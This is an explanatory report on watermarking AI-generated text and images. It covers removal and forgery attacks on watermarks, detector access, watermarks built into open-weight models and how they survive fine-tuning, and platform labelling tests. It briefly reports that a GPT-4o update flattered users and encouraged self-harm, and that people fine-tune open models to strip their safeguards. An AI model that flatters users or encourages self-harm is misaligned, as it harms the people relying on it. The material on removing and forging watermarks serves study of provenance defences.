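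They also tested two image watermarks, one of them the default in the Stable Diffusion models. The default mark's average p-value (the probability that an unmarked picture would match as well by chance) rose from about 1 in 56,000 to about 1 in 5. The other's rose from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 17. GPT-4 again slightly preferred the originals.

Zhang and colleagues' result applies to people who are determined to remove a watermark and can judge the outcome, not to someone who pastes a chatbot's answer straight into a form. They accept that weak watermarks can keep AI output out of training data and make cheating or misinformation less convenient, and they describe their own method as inefficient. It also matters how much of the original the remover wants to keep. A student may accept any good essay, while someone faking a particular minister's speech needs the face and the words to stay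 the same. That leaves fewer acceptable versions, though probably still a great many, because a picture can vary in thousands of details that no viewer would notice.

Edelman and colleagues expect watermark removers' advantage to grow as models improve, because better models will judge quality more reliably but won't make watermarks easier to embed. Better models can also follow more exact instructions, and each extra condition in a request leaves the model fewer choices in which to embed a watermark. Both points have become more relevant since 2023.

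### Removal tests on images

The first large public test of deliberate watermark removal was a challenge at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding, An and colleagues) counts 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, in two tracks that gave teams different amounts of information about the watermarks. The top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of images on average while keeping the visual quality high. A typical team did worse, but one good method is enough because others can copy it.

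By 2026 both watermarks and attacks had become stronger. In WARP, Abud and colleagues found that no watermark withstood every attack they tried. The most destructive attacks used another AI model to redraw the picture, which replaced most of the signal along with the original pixels. Watermarks added to a finished picture were especially vulnerable to this. Some marks built in during generation survived much better, since they affect the picture's composition as well as its fine detail. Their survival doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because WARP applied a fixed list of attacks, while the theorem allows the remover to continue for as long as necessary.

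Methods designed to remove watermarks did the most damage to them for the least visible change to the image. The most robust of the watermarks added after generation was also one of the more visible. Carrying more information did not reliably make a watermark more robust, and a design with 1,024 bits was no more robust than others with far fewer.

Abud and colleagues also tested adding a second watermark on top of the first. Most marks survived a different kind of watermark, but a second one of the same kind usually wiped out the first. Marks from methods that use a key could survive if the two keys differed, and built-in marks were almost unaffected. This can happen in ordinary use, because Google and OpenAI both put SynthID marks on images and someone may well edit a ChatGPT picture in Gemini.

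WARP recommends built-in watermarks wherever a provider can use them. Google adds its SynthID-Image watermark after generation, partly so that one detector covers all its models. By October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Google's researchers made sure the mark survived weak off-the-shelf redrawing models, a more limited goal than surviving the strongest ones.

*MarkNull* (2026) tested the deployed SynthID-Image watermark on 20 pictures from one of Google's image generators, with Gemini as the detector. The watermark withstood one of the attacks but failed badly under the more advanced ones. A sample of 20 is enough to show that removal is possible, but gives only a rough idea of how often it would work.

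### Forgery without the key

A low false alarm rate does not protect against forgery. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, explain that the rate applies to text written independently of the key, which can match the watermark only by chance. A forger is deliberately trying to produce a match and may have seen plenty of watermarked text.

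Researchers have forged text watermarks without having the key. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62% success rate in imitating one published watermark, compared with 6% for an earlier method that used far more data. The imitator had no access to the detector and no details of the watermark. *DITTO* (2025) found that when an attacker's model imitated a trusted model's watermark, a detector would attribute the attacker's text, such as fake news, to the trusted model. The imitation did not noticeably lower the quality of the writing. These results come from research settings, so they don't show how often forgery would succeed against Claude's or ChatGPT's watermark as the companies run it.

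*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* describes earlier research on a forgery that doesn't require imitating a watermark, in which someone inserts false or harmful content into genuinely watermarked text. Suppose Claude writes a 600-word leaflet about a medicine and someone changes the maximum dose. Nearly all the words are still Claude's, so the detector still finds the watermark, and a reader may blame Claude for the dangerous dose. A watermark that survives more editing also lets a forger change more of the text without losing it.

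Image watermarks have a similar problem. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, showed that an outsider could forge a user's watermark after seeing a single marked image. Training a watermark to survive attacks made forgery easier, because the detector became better at finding the mark in anything that contained a trace of it. They propose a training method that they found reduces forgery without giving up robustness. In SynthID-Image, Google addresses forgery by making each mark depend on the picture it goes into, so a mark copied from one picture should not work on another.

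*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) compared several built-in image watermarks. One resisted forgery well but handled ordinary distortion badly. Another preserved image quality but was vulnerable to both removal and forgery. The paper's own design matched the first on forgery resistance and the second on image quality, and it survived ordinary distortion reasonably well, so these goals may not always conflict. However, new designs often do best in their inventors' own tests, and this result doesn't show how well the watermark would withstand outside attempts to break it.

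Forged watermarks harm different people in text and in images. A forger watermarks text by choosing its words, so they can't mark a genuine letter without rewriting it. Forged text mainly harms the company whose model appears to have written it, or a person accused of using that model. In images, a forger can add a watermark to a real photograph with almost no visible change, which harms the photographer and the people in the picture.

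Innocent people's writing can also carry a watermark that nobody forged. Lin and colleagues point out that someone who reads a chatbot's answer and then substantially rewrites it falls outside the usual guarantee, because their text is no longer independent of the key. They add that even fully human writing may drift towards watermarked patterns as people read more AI text. A model trained on text from a watermarked model can also inherit the signal, and a detector may then attribute the new model's writing to the wrong company.

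How strongly a detected watermark suggests that a chatbot wrote the text depends on whether anyone had a reason to forge the mark. Few people would forge a watermark on a classmate's homework, so a clear detection there is still strong evidence that the chatbot wrote it. Detection is weaker evidence for a leaked memo that embarrasses an AI company, because an enemy of the company would gain by forging its watermark.

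### Who should be able to run the detector

If a provider keeps its watermark detector secret, outsiders have to rely on the provider's word, as they do with Claude's text watermark. If it lets people submit content to the detector, anyone trying to remove a watermark can use the results to check whether it is gone.

Google's researchers suggest limiting how many queries a user can make and giving the marking software only to trusted customers. They aim to make attacks by outsiders impractical at scale, which they consider more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the detector. Such limits help against people who need the detector's results, but not against the remover in the impossibility theorem or the imitator in *RLSpoofer*, since neither uses the detector. The limits also make the detector less useful to newsrooms and platforms, which may have thousands of legitimate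 queries a day.

An open detector solves the problem of trust but makes marks much easier to remove. Google's researchers call it "particularly easy" to make an openly available detector miss a mark. They worry more about forgery in that setting, and would limit it through the hidden message each mark carries. They also warn that an open version can expose a secret one from the same family, since an attack on one may work on the other.

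A provider also has to plan for its watermark key leaking. If a signing key leaks, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate without invalidating files that have earlier trusted timestamps. A watermark has no independent date, so the detector can't use one to separate genuine items from later forgeries. If a key leaked on 1 March, a detector that still used it would accept forgeries made in April, while withdrawing the key would make the detector miss every genuine item marked with it before March. The provider can't put a new mark on pictures that people have already downloaded. Google's researchers describe a similar difficulty with old versions of a watermark, because the detector has to keep recognising them despite any weaknesses they have.

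Changing keys regularly limits how much content a single leak affects and gives an imitator less text to learn from under any one key. But the detector has to try every old key, which increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a provider changes its text key every month and keeps five years of keys. Each text goes through 60 tests, so keeping the overall false alarm rate at 1% requires a rate of about 0.017% per test. Under the green-list formula, that raises the threshold for z from about 2.3 to 3.6. A text with 65% green words needs about 60 words on average to reach the lower threshold and about 140 to reach the higher one. If the checker knows when someone wrote the text, it can try only the key from that month, but a date on an anonymous text is easy to fake.

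A record of everything the provider has generated would help if the watermark key leaks. Google's researchers explored storing a fingerprint of each image and counting a picture as Google's only if it has the right watermark and resembles an image in the store. A forger with the key would then have to start from an image the provider had generated. Storage is expensive and false matches increase as the store grows, so they expect a provider to keep fingerprints only for a set period. The check would miss forgeries that claim to be older than that.

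### Watermarks that anyone can check

Cryptographers have tried to avoid the choice between secret and open detectors by using two keys, as digital signatures do. In the public version of Lin and colleagues' scheme, the provider keeps secret the key that adds the watermark and publishes the key that detects it. They prove that no efficient forger, even one who has the public key and can request as much marked text as they like, can produce a text that passes detection unless it closely resembles something the model wrote for that forger. The same proof shows that the watermark survives small changes to the text.

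The detector can also return the passage a text came from. In the example of the altered leaflet, a reader could see that Claude had given a different dose. A teacher could see what the chatbot wrote and how much the student had changed. Without the original passage, the reader learns only that the text is close to a genuine output, and even a very close text can have the opposite meaning.

The proof covers substitutions, so rewriting that adds, drops or reorders material can fall outside it, and translation certainly does. Lin and colleagues provide a mathematical construction but no measurements from a working chatbot, so it is still unknown how long a text it would need or how much it would slow a model down. The impossibility theorem also applies to public watermarks, so a scheme like this one can at best be strong against forgery but weak against removal.

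*TANGO* (2026) lists other defences against forgery, including statistical tests that detect some imitated marks and the use of separate neural networks for marking and detecting, which makes a public detector less useful to forgers. For images, *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) suggests that larger watermarks could eventually hold a complete record of origin with its cryptographic signature. Anyone could then verify the signature even if a platform had dropped the metadata. But a signature fails if even one bit is wrong, and the paper names recovering the message reliably after ordinary processing as the main open problem. WARP's 1,024-bit design shows how hard it is to make a large message robust.

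### Do combined marks answer these problems?

Defenders of watermarking reply that nobody expects one mark to do everything. Google's researchers expect companies to use watermarks alongside signed metadata and searches for matching images. If a picture's metadata survived posting 40% of the time and its watermark 85%, and the losses were independent, at least one would survive 91% of the time. In practice the losses are not fully independent, because redrawing a picture to remove the watermark also removes the metadata.

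Combining two marks also means the checker must decide whether to require one or both. If either mark is enough, a remover has to defeat both, but a forger has to fake only the weaker one. Requiring both makes forgery harder, but losing either mark then hides the origin. A platform that labels AI images to inform its users could accept either mark. A court or newspaper about to accuse someone should want both, or a match in the provider's own records.

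Combining marks protects against evasion less than it seems to, because one skilled person can build a removal tool and share it. InfoQ reported that removal tools appeared within hours of the August 2026 rollouts. Once a tool is available, an ordinary user only has to find it and run it, though it may not work or may spoil the text.

Still, most people who use a chatbot for a cover letter or a product picture have no reason to look for a removal tool. Their marks only have to survive ordinary handling, and the results for that are fairly good for images and for long texts with light editing. Laboratory tests can't show how many people will bother to remove a mark, which probably depends on what happens when a detector finds one. Few people will care if a mark only adds a small label, but many more will if a student could lose a grade or a seller could lose a listing. Detectors will then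 catch a smaller share of marked content where the mark matters most.

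## Why open-weight models weaken marking

An open-weight model runs on its user's computer, and so do the steps at which a hosted provider would add marks.

### What the developer no longer controls

The green-list method and SynthID-Text work inside the program that picks each token from the model's probabilities. A developer can publish a version of this program that adds the watermark, but users can run one that doesn't without losing quality. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats such watermarks as inapplicable to open models. Users of open image generators can also leave out the watermark, because an encoder like SynthID-Image's runs on the finished picture, and the Tree-Ring pattern goes into the starting noise, which the user's software supplies.

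Signed metadata fails similarly because a PC's owner controls any signing key or program on it. If the developer put its own key in the download, everyone with a copy could sign any file in the developer's name. A separate key for each machine would identify only that copy of the software, and a remote signing server would still sign whatever the user's program sent. Any of these would let an honest designer label a picture as AI-generated, but none would force anyone else to do so.

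The developer also can't take a release back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, in the same way. Likewise, if a watermark key leaks, a hosted provider can switch to a new one the same day, while an open-weight developer can only put the new mark in its next release.

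A developer could keep some control by releasing only part of a model and running the remaining layers on its own servers. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a trial stage before a full release, but they do not count it as an open-weight release because users could not run the whole model independently. Exchanging data between the user's machine and the server for every token is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.

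### Training a model to write marked text

The remaining option is to build the mark into the parameters, so that the model produces marked output whatever program picks the tokens. One way is distillation, in which the developer runs the model with an ordinary watermark, such as a green list, and trains a copy to imitate the marked output. The copy then favours green tokens by itself, and the usual detector works on its text.

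*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the fluency of text from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with that of text from a distilled green-list version. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, so lower figures usually mean more fluent text. It was 3.6 for the unmarked model and 4.9 for the distilled version. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector caught 83% of the distilled model's 200-token texts.

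A model distilled to reproduce a watermark learns the pattern only partly, and does especially badly when the pattern depends on many preceding tokens. Distilled watermarks therefore usually depend on one preceding token or none, which makes them easier to forge.

Xue and colleagues propose OpenMark, which trains the pattern together with the model so that the model can learn it. A small second network scores every possible next token based on the preceding ten words, and training adjusts both this network and the model. The developer keeps the network secret and detects the mark by averaging its scores over a text. On Llama-3-8B, the detector caught 92% of marked texts at a 1% false alarm rate, with a perplexity of 4.2. Accuracy on four reasoning tests fell by at most 0.43 percentage points, but task accuracy fell by 8.4% for an AI agent built on a related model.

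Many people use specialised versions of a model, and distillation works badly on those. *WAPITI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that distilling a watermark into a version of Llama-2-7B trained for mathematics cut the model's score on school maths problems almost to zero and left the mark barely detectable. Distillation needs about 320,000 examples, and the maths material yielded only about 2% of that number.

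Their solution is to distil the watermark into the general model once, subtract the original parameters from the marked ones, and add the difference to each specialised version:

marked specialised model = specialised model + λ × (marked general model − original general model)

λ (lambda) sets the strength. The method needs no further training, and the usual detector still works. For the maths model, a marked text outscored an unmarked one 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and perplexity was 4.15, against 4.03 for a watermark applied during sampling. The maths score hardly changed. The transfer was much weaker on a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, whose chat version reached only 61%. The developer has to keep the difference secret, because anyone who had it could subtract it again.

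### Small secret changes to the parameters

Distillation takes a lot of computing. *GaussMark* (2025) avoids training by adding a little random noise, which serves as the secret key, to some of the model's parameters. Language models tolerate such small changes, and generation is as fast as before.

To check a text, the detector takes the original model and works out how the probability of the text would change if each of the selected parameters rose slightly. This gives a list of numbers called a gradient. If the text came from the marked model, the gradient should tend to point the same way as the noise. The score is

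z = (ξ · g) / (σ × |g|)

where ξ (xi) is the noise, σ (sigma) is its typical size, g is the gradient and |g| is the gradient's length. For a text that has nothing to do with the key, z behaves like a draw from the standard bell curve, so it exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time. But that guarantee is an average over all possible keys, so it has the weakness that Dao and colleagues found in other watermarks.

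More noise makes the mark easier to detect and the writing worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) improves this trade-off by starting with weak noise and then training the model with GaussMark's score as a reward. Training reinforces the model's higher-scoring passages and penalizes drift away from good text. On news passages from Llama-2-7B, detection at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 71% to 98%, while perplexity was 6.75, compared with 6.78 for GaussMark and 6.55 for the unmarked model. SynthID-Text caught 99% in the same test. MarkTune's mark survived translation into French and back in 83% of cases, against 61% for SynthID-Text, probably because MarkTune's mark doesn't depend on particular sequences of words.

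*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, August 2026) describes a method that changes only the model's final layer, which turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into a score for each token. The changed layer blends a fixed set of green lists according to that summary. Passages with similar meanings get similar blends, so a paraphrase keeps much of the mark. The detector still identified 91% of texts from Llama-2-7B after another model had paraphrased them, compared with 60% for a distilled green list.

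The OpenStamp detector needs both the marked model and the original. It calculates log(marked probability ÷ original probability) for each token and averages the results. If the marked model gives "overcast" a 22% chance and the original gives it 20%, the word counts slightly in favour of the mark. Bakshi and colleagues compared OpenStamp with its rivals on Llama-2-7B, adjusting each to a similar perplexity and a 1% false alarm rate. OpenStamp detected more than 99% of marked texts, while GaussMark and the distilled green list detected about half. The OpenStamp-marked model's accuracy on three standard tests did not differ significantly from the unmarked model's.

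The detector must run the model on every text it checks, which takes far more computation than counting green words. It also has no general guarantee on its false alarm rate, because typical scores for unmarked text vary with who or what wrote it. A threshold that suits news articles might be wrong for legal contracts or for text from another company's chatbot.

The developer must also keep the original final layer private, because anyone with both versions could work out the secret change. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose original parameters are already public. The same problem affects the other methods, since a user can run the unmarked original instead.

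### A proof that removal is hard

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, proves that a mark in a model's parameters can be impossible to remove under certain assumptions. The method adds a secret random number, called a bias, to the score the model gives each token. Each token's bias stays the same in every context, and tokens with positive biases appear slightly more often. The detector adds up the biases of all the distinct tokens in a text. The total should be near zero for unmarked text, and for marked text it grows with length.

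The proof treats each version of the model as a point in a space with one dimension for every token in the vocabulary. A user who wants to remove the mark knows where the marked model is and that the original is nearby, but not in which direction. With tens of thousands of dimensions, a guessed direction hardly ever points towards the original. To remove the mark, the user has to make a change nearly √n times as large as the one that added it, where n is the size of the vocabulary, and a change that large ruins the model.

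Christ and colleagues assume that the marked model is the user's best guess at the original, and that the original is equally likely to lie in any direction from it. They accept that no mark could stop a user who knew enough about good text to train their own model, which is consistent with the proof that strong watermarks are impossible. For detection from text, they also assume that the user changes only the biases. Further training on ordinary text violates both assumptions, because it brings in outside information about good writing and normally changes other parameters too.

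The guarantee is also weak for texts of ordinary length. At one fairly weak setting, the proof allows the detector to miss up to 44% of texts with 100 distinct tokens, and most of the 300-token responses in the experiments had fewer distinct tokens than that. The detector did better in practice, catching at least 80% of responses from a small model at stronger settings. On a larger model, with the mark at its strongest setting, Christ and colleagues added random noise twice as large as the mark's. The quality score fell from about 60 out of 100 to zero, but the detector still caught about half of the texts.

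The more serious weakness is that popular open models have no biases in their last layer. Xue and colleagues point out that added biases are therefore easy to find and remove.

### What survives when people adapt the model

People often alter open models for reasons unrelated to marks. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One kind of alteration, quantization, stores the parameters with fewer digits so a large model fits on an ordinary computer. Merging blends the parameters of two or more models. Fine-tuning is further training, usually to make a model better at one kind of task. A light version trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

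Gloaguen and colleagues tested marks against all of these on Llama-2-7B. The table shows the share of 200-token texts that the detectors caught at a 5% false alarm rate. An unmarked model would score about 5%. Each figure comes from 100 texts, so it could be off by up to about 10 percentage points.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
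| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Light fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% | 94% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 500 steps | 75% | 69% | 67% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Quantization hardly affects the mark, since it is designed to keep the model's behaviour the same. These figures don't support Casper and colleagues, who cite this study for the claim that marks can become undetectable after quantization. Full fine-tuning on web text weakens the mark most, probably because ordinary writing contains green words only as often as chance predicts, so a model trained on it goes back to using them at that rate. By contrast, Xue and colleagues found that their mark remained detectable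 after further training on marked text.

Newer marking methods survive further training for longer, though not indefinitely. Xue and colleagues marked models with OpenMark, then trained them on maths problems. At a 5% false alarm rate, the share of texts detected fell from 99% to 70% after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500. With the best earlier method in their comparison, it fell to 48% and 23% at the same points. At a 1% false alarm rate, OpenMark's detection rates at those points were 43% and 17%.

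*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports better results for models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, known as experts. Its method ties the mark to certain experts. After 1,000 steps of training on web text, the detector caught 60% of texts from one such model and 66% from another at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 17–19% for a distilled green list. Most of the drop in detection came in the first 500 steps, and the rate then levelled off.

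Results for OpenStamp differ between research groups. Bakshi and colleagues found that its mark faded during further training on web text but remained more detectable than its rivals' marks. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested it again in November in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. Quantizing the model and removing 30% of its parameters made little difference, but 500 steps of light fine-tuning cut detection from 95% to 29% on Llama-2-7B and from 85% to 12% on Mistral-7B.

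Part of the gap comes from how Shekhar and colleagues set up the test. Their texts had 64 tokens instead of 200, so each gave less evidence. They also flagged a text only if it was at least 100 times more likely under the marked model than under the original. For text from the original model, that ratio averages 1, so at most one text in 100 can reach 100. The rule was stricter than necessary and flagged none of 500 unmarked texts. After fine-tuning, a marked text from the Llama model still outscored an unmarked one 97.5% of the time, so a lower threshold would have recovered many of the missed texts. But the one-in-100 limit covers only text from the original model, and a lower threshold could raise false alarms on human writing.

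A mark fades fastest on the kind of text a model was most recently trained to produce. Bakshi and colleagues trained marked versions of Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, as developers routinely do before release. They then tested detection of the mark on news passages and on answers to instructions, at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Mark | News passages | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |
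| Christ and colleagues | 97% | 71% |
| Distilled green list | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |

If a company adapts a marked model to answer customers' letters, the mark may therefore fade from the replies, even if the company did not intend to remove it. It may survive in text the company does not use the model to write, such as news articles.

One remedy is to train the model on much more marked text before release. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small older model, using about 9 billion tokens of marked text instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on maths, the detector caught 81–91% of the model's texts at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 48% when the model had been trained on less marked text. After the same amount of further training on web text, the gain was smaller, from 47% to 57–63%. Doing this for a large modern model would be expensive.

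### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of gpt-oss-120b. Larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, so results from small models may be too optimistic.

Researchers have also mostly tested one change at a time, although people often combine them. Someone might download a model that a stranger merged from three fine-tuned versions, then quantize it to fit a laptop. Casper and colleagues found no standard test of realistic combinations. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing merges of several fine-tuned models and repeated merging. It also introduces the first mark designed to survive merging. Gloaguen and colleagues left out fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which was much less common among open models when they wrote.

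The fine-tuning tests mostly imitate people who train a model on general material, whether or not they want to remove the mark. A skilled attacker who knows how a particular mark works could probably remove it more effectively, so the survival rates measure how well marks withstand ordinary fine-tuning, not targeted attacks.

Even a modest loss of detection makes a flag less reliable. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them from a model marked with OpenMark, using a detector with a 1% false alarm rate. If the students used the model as released, the detector would flag about 46 of their essays and wrongly flag about 10 others. If they used a version with 1,500 steps of further training, and detection worked no better on essays than on the test texts, it would flag about 9 of their essays and still wrongly flag about 10 others, so more than half the flags would be wrong.

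The school would also need access to the detector. As with hosted models, each developer holds its own secret. For GaussMark, MarkTune and OpenStamp, the developer also holds a private copy of the original model.

A correct match is also weaker evidence for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. A hosted provider may be able to look up which account generated a text, but an open-weight developer has no such record. Gloaguen and colleagues do not treat forgery as a basic problem for these marks, because a user can get the model itself to write something harmful, and the text will carry a genuine mark. The mark therefore identifies weights that anyone could have downloaded, and it does not implicate the developer.

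### Open image and video models

Marks in the parameters of image models have had less testing against fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues applied an existing image watermark to a model that builds pictures from tokens. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector identified 90% of the model's pictures, and a standard measure of image quality worsened by 4.6%. They did not report whether that model's mark survived further training. The results for text suggest caution, although image models have a different structure and might retain a mark better or worse.

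Few developers of open models describe any marking. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded text and multimodal models released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. They also read the reports for image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, such as FLUX, Wan2.x, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. None of the reports mentioned any method for tracing the model or its output.

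A model may have a mark even if its report doesn't mention one, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Stable Diffusion models had a default watermark, one of the two image marks that Zhang, Edelman and colleagues removed in their 2023 experiments, but the technical report for version 1 doesn't mention any such method. Whether a mark is on by default also depends on the software. If a developer's own program adds the watermark, another program that loads the same parameters can leave it out. Someone who wants to know whether pictures from FLUX or Wan2.x carry a mark would therefore have to test the output of each popular program.

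The reports show that marking is not yet a normal part of an open release. Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations: developers don't use marking methods, they use them without saying so, or the methods are not good enough yet. The survival results make the third explanation plausible for marks in the parameters. It doesn't explain why the reports contain no mention of simple default marks, which take little effort to add and which developers of hosted image models already use.

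### Users who change nothing and users who switch

The case for marking models by default depends on most users not trying to avoid the mark. Someone who downloads a model to draft emails or illustrate a blog has little reason to look for an unmarked version. If they only quantize the model, the mark should survive almost intact. A developer that marked its next release would make these users' output traceable with a small loss in quality, and could improve the mark with each version.

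The case against marking open-weight models is that anyone who wants to avoid the mark can choose another model. Unmarked models are already on millions of machines, and nobody can recall them. Casper and colleagues put the best open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a person who avoids a newly marked model gives up little. Suppose 900 people each post one text from an unmodified marked model, and 100 scammers each post one from an older unmarked model. A detector that catches 92% of marked texts would find 828 of the 1,000 AI texts but none of the scams. That would help someone estimate how much AI text a site contains, but it wouldn't help the site's fraud team find the scammers.

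Evidence on harmful media supports the second view in one area. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and other researchers, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Both cases involve altered models, and marks in text models survive fine-tuning worse than other changes. A default mark in the original release would probably do little here unless it survived fine-tuning.

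It is less clear how far this extends to other harms. Researchers name open models among the common tools for deepfakes, but that does not show what share of deepfakes comes from them. Casper and colleagues are uncertain how much harm open models add beyond what closed models would allow. Measuring the share of harmful items that marks could reach would require knowing which model made each one. For unmarked items, investigators have to infer the model from style, seized computers or what the makers say.

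## What platforms preserve and what a missing mark means

Most people come across AI images and videos in a social media feed. By then the platform has processed the file, usually deleted part of it, and may have added a label. The platform, as well as the company that runs the generator, therefore affects what a viewer can learn about the file's origin.

### From download to feed

The picture of a flooded high street has a Content Credential and a SynthID watermark when it leaves OpenAI's servers, but the credential may be lost before the ChatGPT user posts the picture. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that some saved copies of videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had no credential before anyone posted them. A screenshot of the picture also lacks the credential, though it may keep the watermark.

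When a picture is uploaded, the platform's software can read any metadata still attached. It then re-encodes the picture into new, smaller copies for different screens, and viewers receive only those copies. Platforms often discard metadata at this point to save bandwidth and protect privacy, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025). The privacy concern is serious because a phone may record the location of someone's home in a photo, but a platform could delete the location and keep a record of AI origin. It could also check the old manifest and sign a new one for the smaller copy, as editing programs do.

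A platform can read a credential before deleting it, so deleting the credential and failing to label the post are separate faults. If the platform labels the post but deletes the credential, viewers can't verify the label. The label may also be lost when someone saves the video and posts it elsewhere, as TikTok (2025) acknowledged.

### Test uploads

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded one Sora video with a valid credential to eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was not real, and it put the notice in the description, which they had to click to see. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

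A larger test that autumn had less bleak results. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool, and Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. On 21 September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested ten popular generators in *Drowning in AI Slop*, asking each for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. They posted the resulting 17 files on four platforms. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of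 the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files had contained machine-readable marks.

The table shows what each platform looks for and the share of test files it labelled.

| Platform | What it looks for | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Marks from Meta's tools; "industry-standard" signals | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | Marks from its own tools; C2PA manifests | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
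| YouTube | Marks from its own tools; C2PA manifests; an internal detector | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Does not say | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | C2PA manifests | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | Ordinary photo metadata; some C2PA manifests; its own classifiers | 67% | Not tested |

The two tests used different files, and a few uploads per platform give only a rough percentage. Instagram's improvement still looks real, because in September it labelled all five files from the three companies whose tools Indicator had used.

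Many of the misses in March had mundane causes. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, the press industry's technical standards body, explains that Meta's generator recorded an image's AI origin in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same information in a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to check only the photo metadata and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest checked both, but it recognised OpenAI's manifests and not Google's because the two companies used different versions of the standard. IPTC advised generator companies to write the information in both places.

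Some mismatches remained in September. TikTok says it reads C2PA manifests, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, both of which had valid credentials. X, which doesn't disclose its methods, labelled both. YouTube recognised all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts. Most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's public checking tools could generally still find the marks they check for, which include SynthID. A viewer who doubted the flooded high street could therefore save the picture and upload it to one of those tools, even if the platform showed no label. Watermarks largely survive upload, but platforms still have to check for them. TikTok left the ChatGPT image unlabelled even though it had both a SynthID watermark and a credential.

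Some platforms now label files that have no embedded mark. The two files from the generator Luma had only a visible logo, yet Instagram labelled the image and YouTube labelled the video. YouTube had introduced its internal detector in May. Such a detector can catch unmarked content, but like any classifier, it makes mistakes.

A label may also be hard to see. In a sample of public posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the description, one or two clicks away. TikTok and X showed all their labels on the post.

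### TikTok joins the committee and Apple goes its own way

TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. In its announcement, C2PA said TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, up from the 1.3 billion videos TikTok had reported in November 2025. These totals don't show how many credentials TikTok reads, because they include labels that creators added themselves.

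Of the four platforms in the September test, only TikTok consistently wrote its AI labels into downloaded files, both as ordinary metadata and as a Content Credential. TikTok also adds an invisible watermark to content from its own AI tools. Only TikTok can read that watermark, so it helps identify a video re-uploaded to TikTok but not one posted on YouTube.

Apple's Reference Image mode, announced in September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro, signs data at the camera's sensor. Apple's servers then turn the data into a viewable photograph and sign the result, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes. Apple (2026) argues that systems based on C2PA attach information only after capture, and that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can undermine them without viewers being able to detect it. It adds that these systems may expose photographers who are in danger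 by tying a picture to a device or person.

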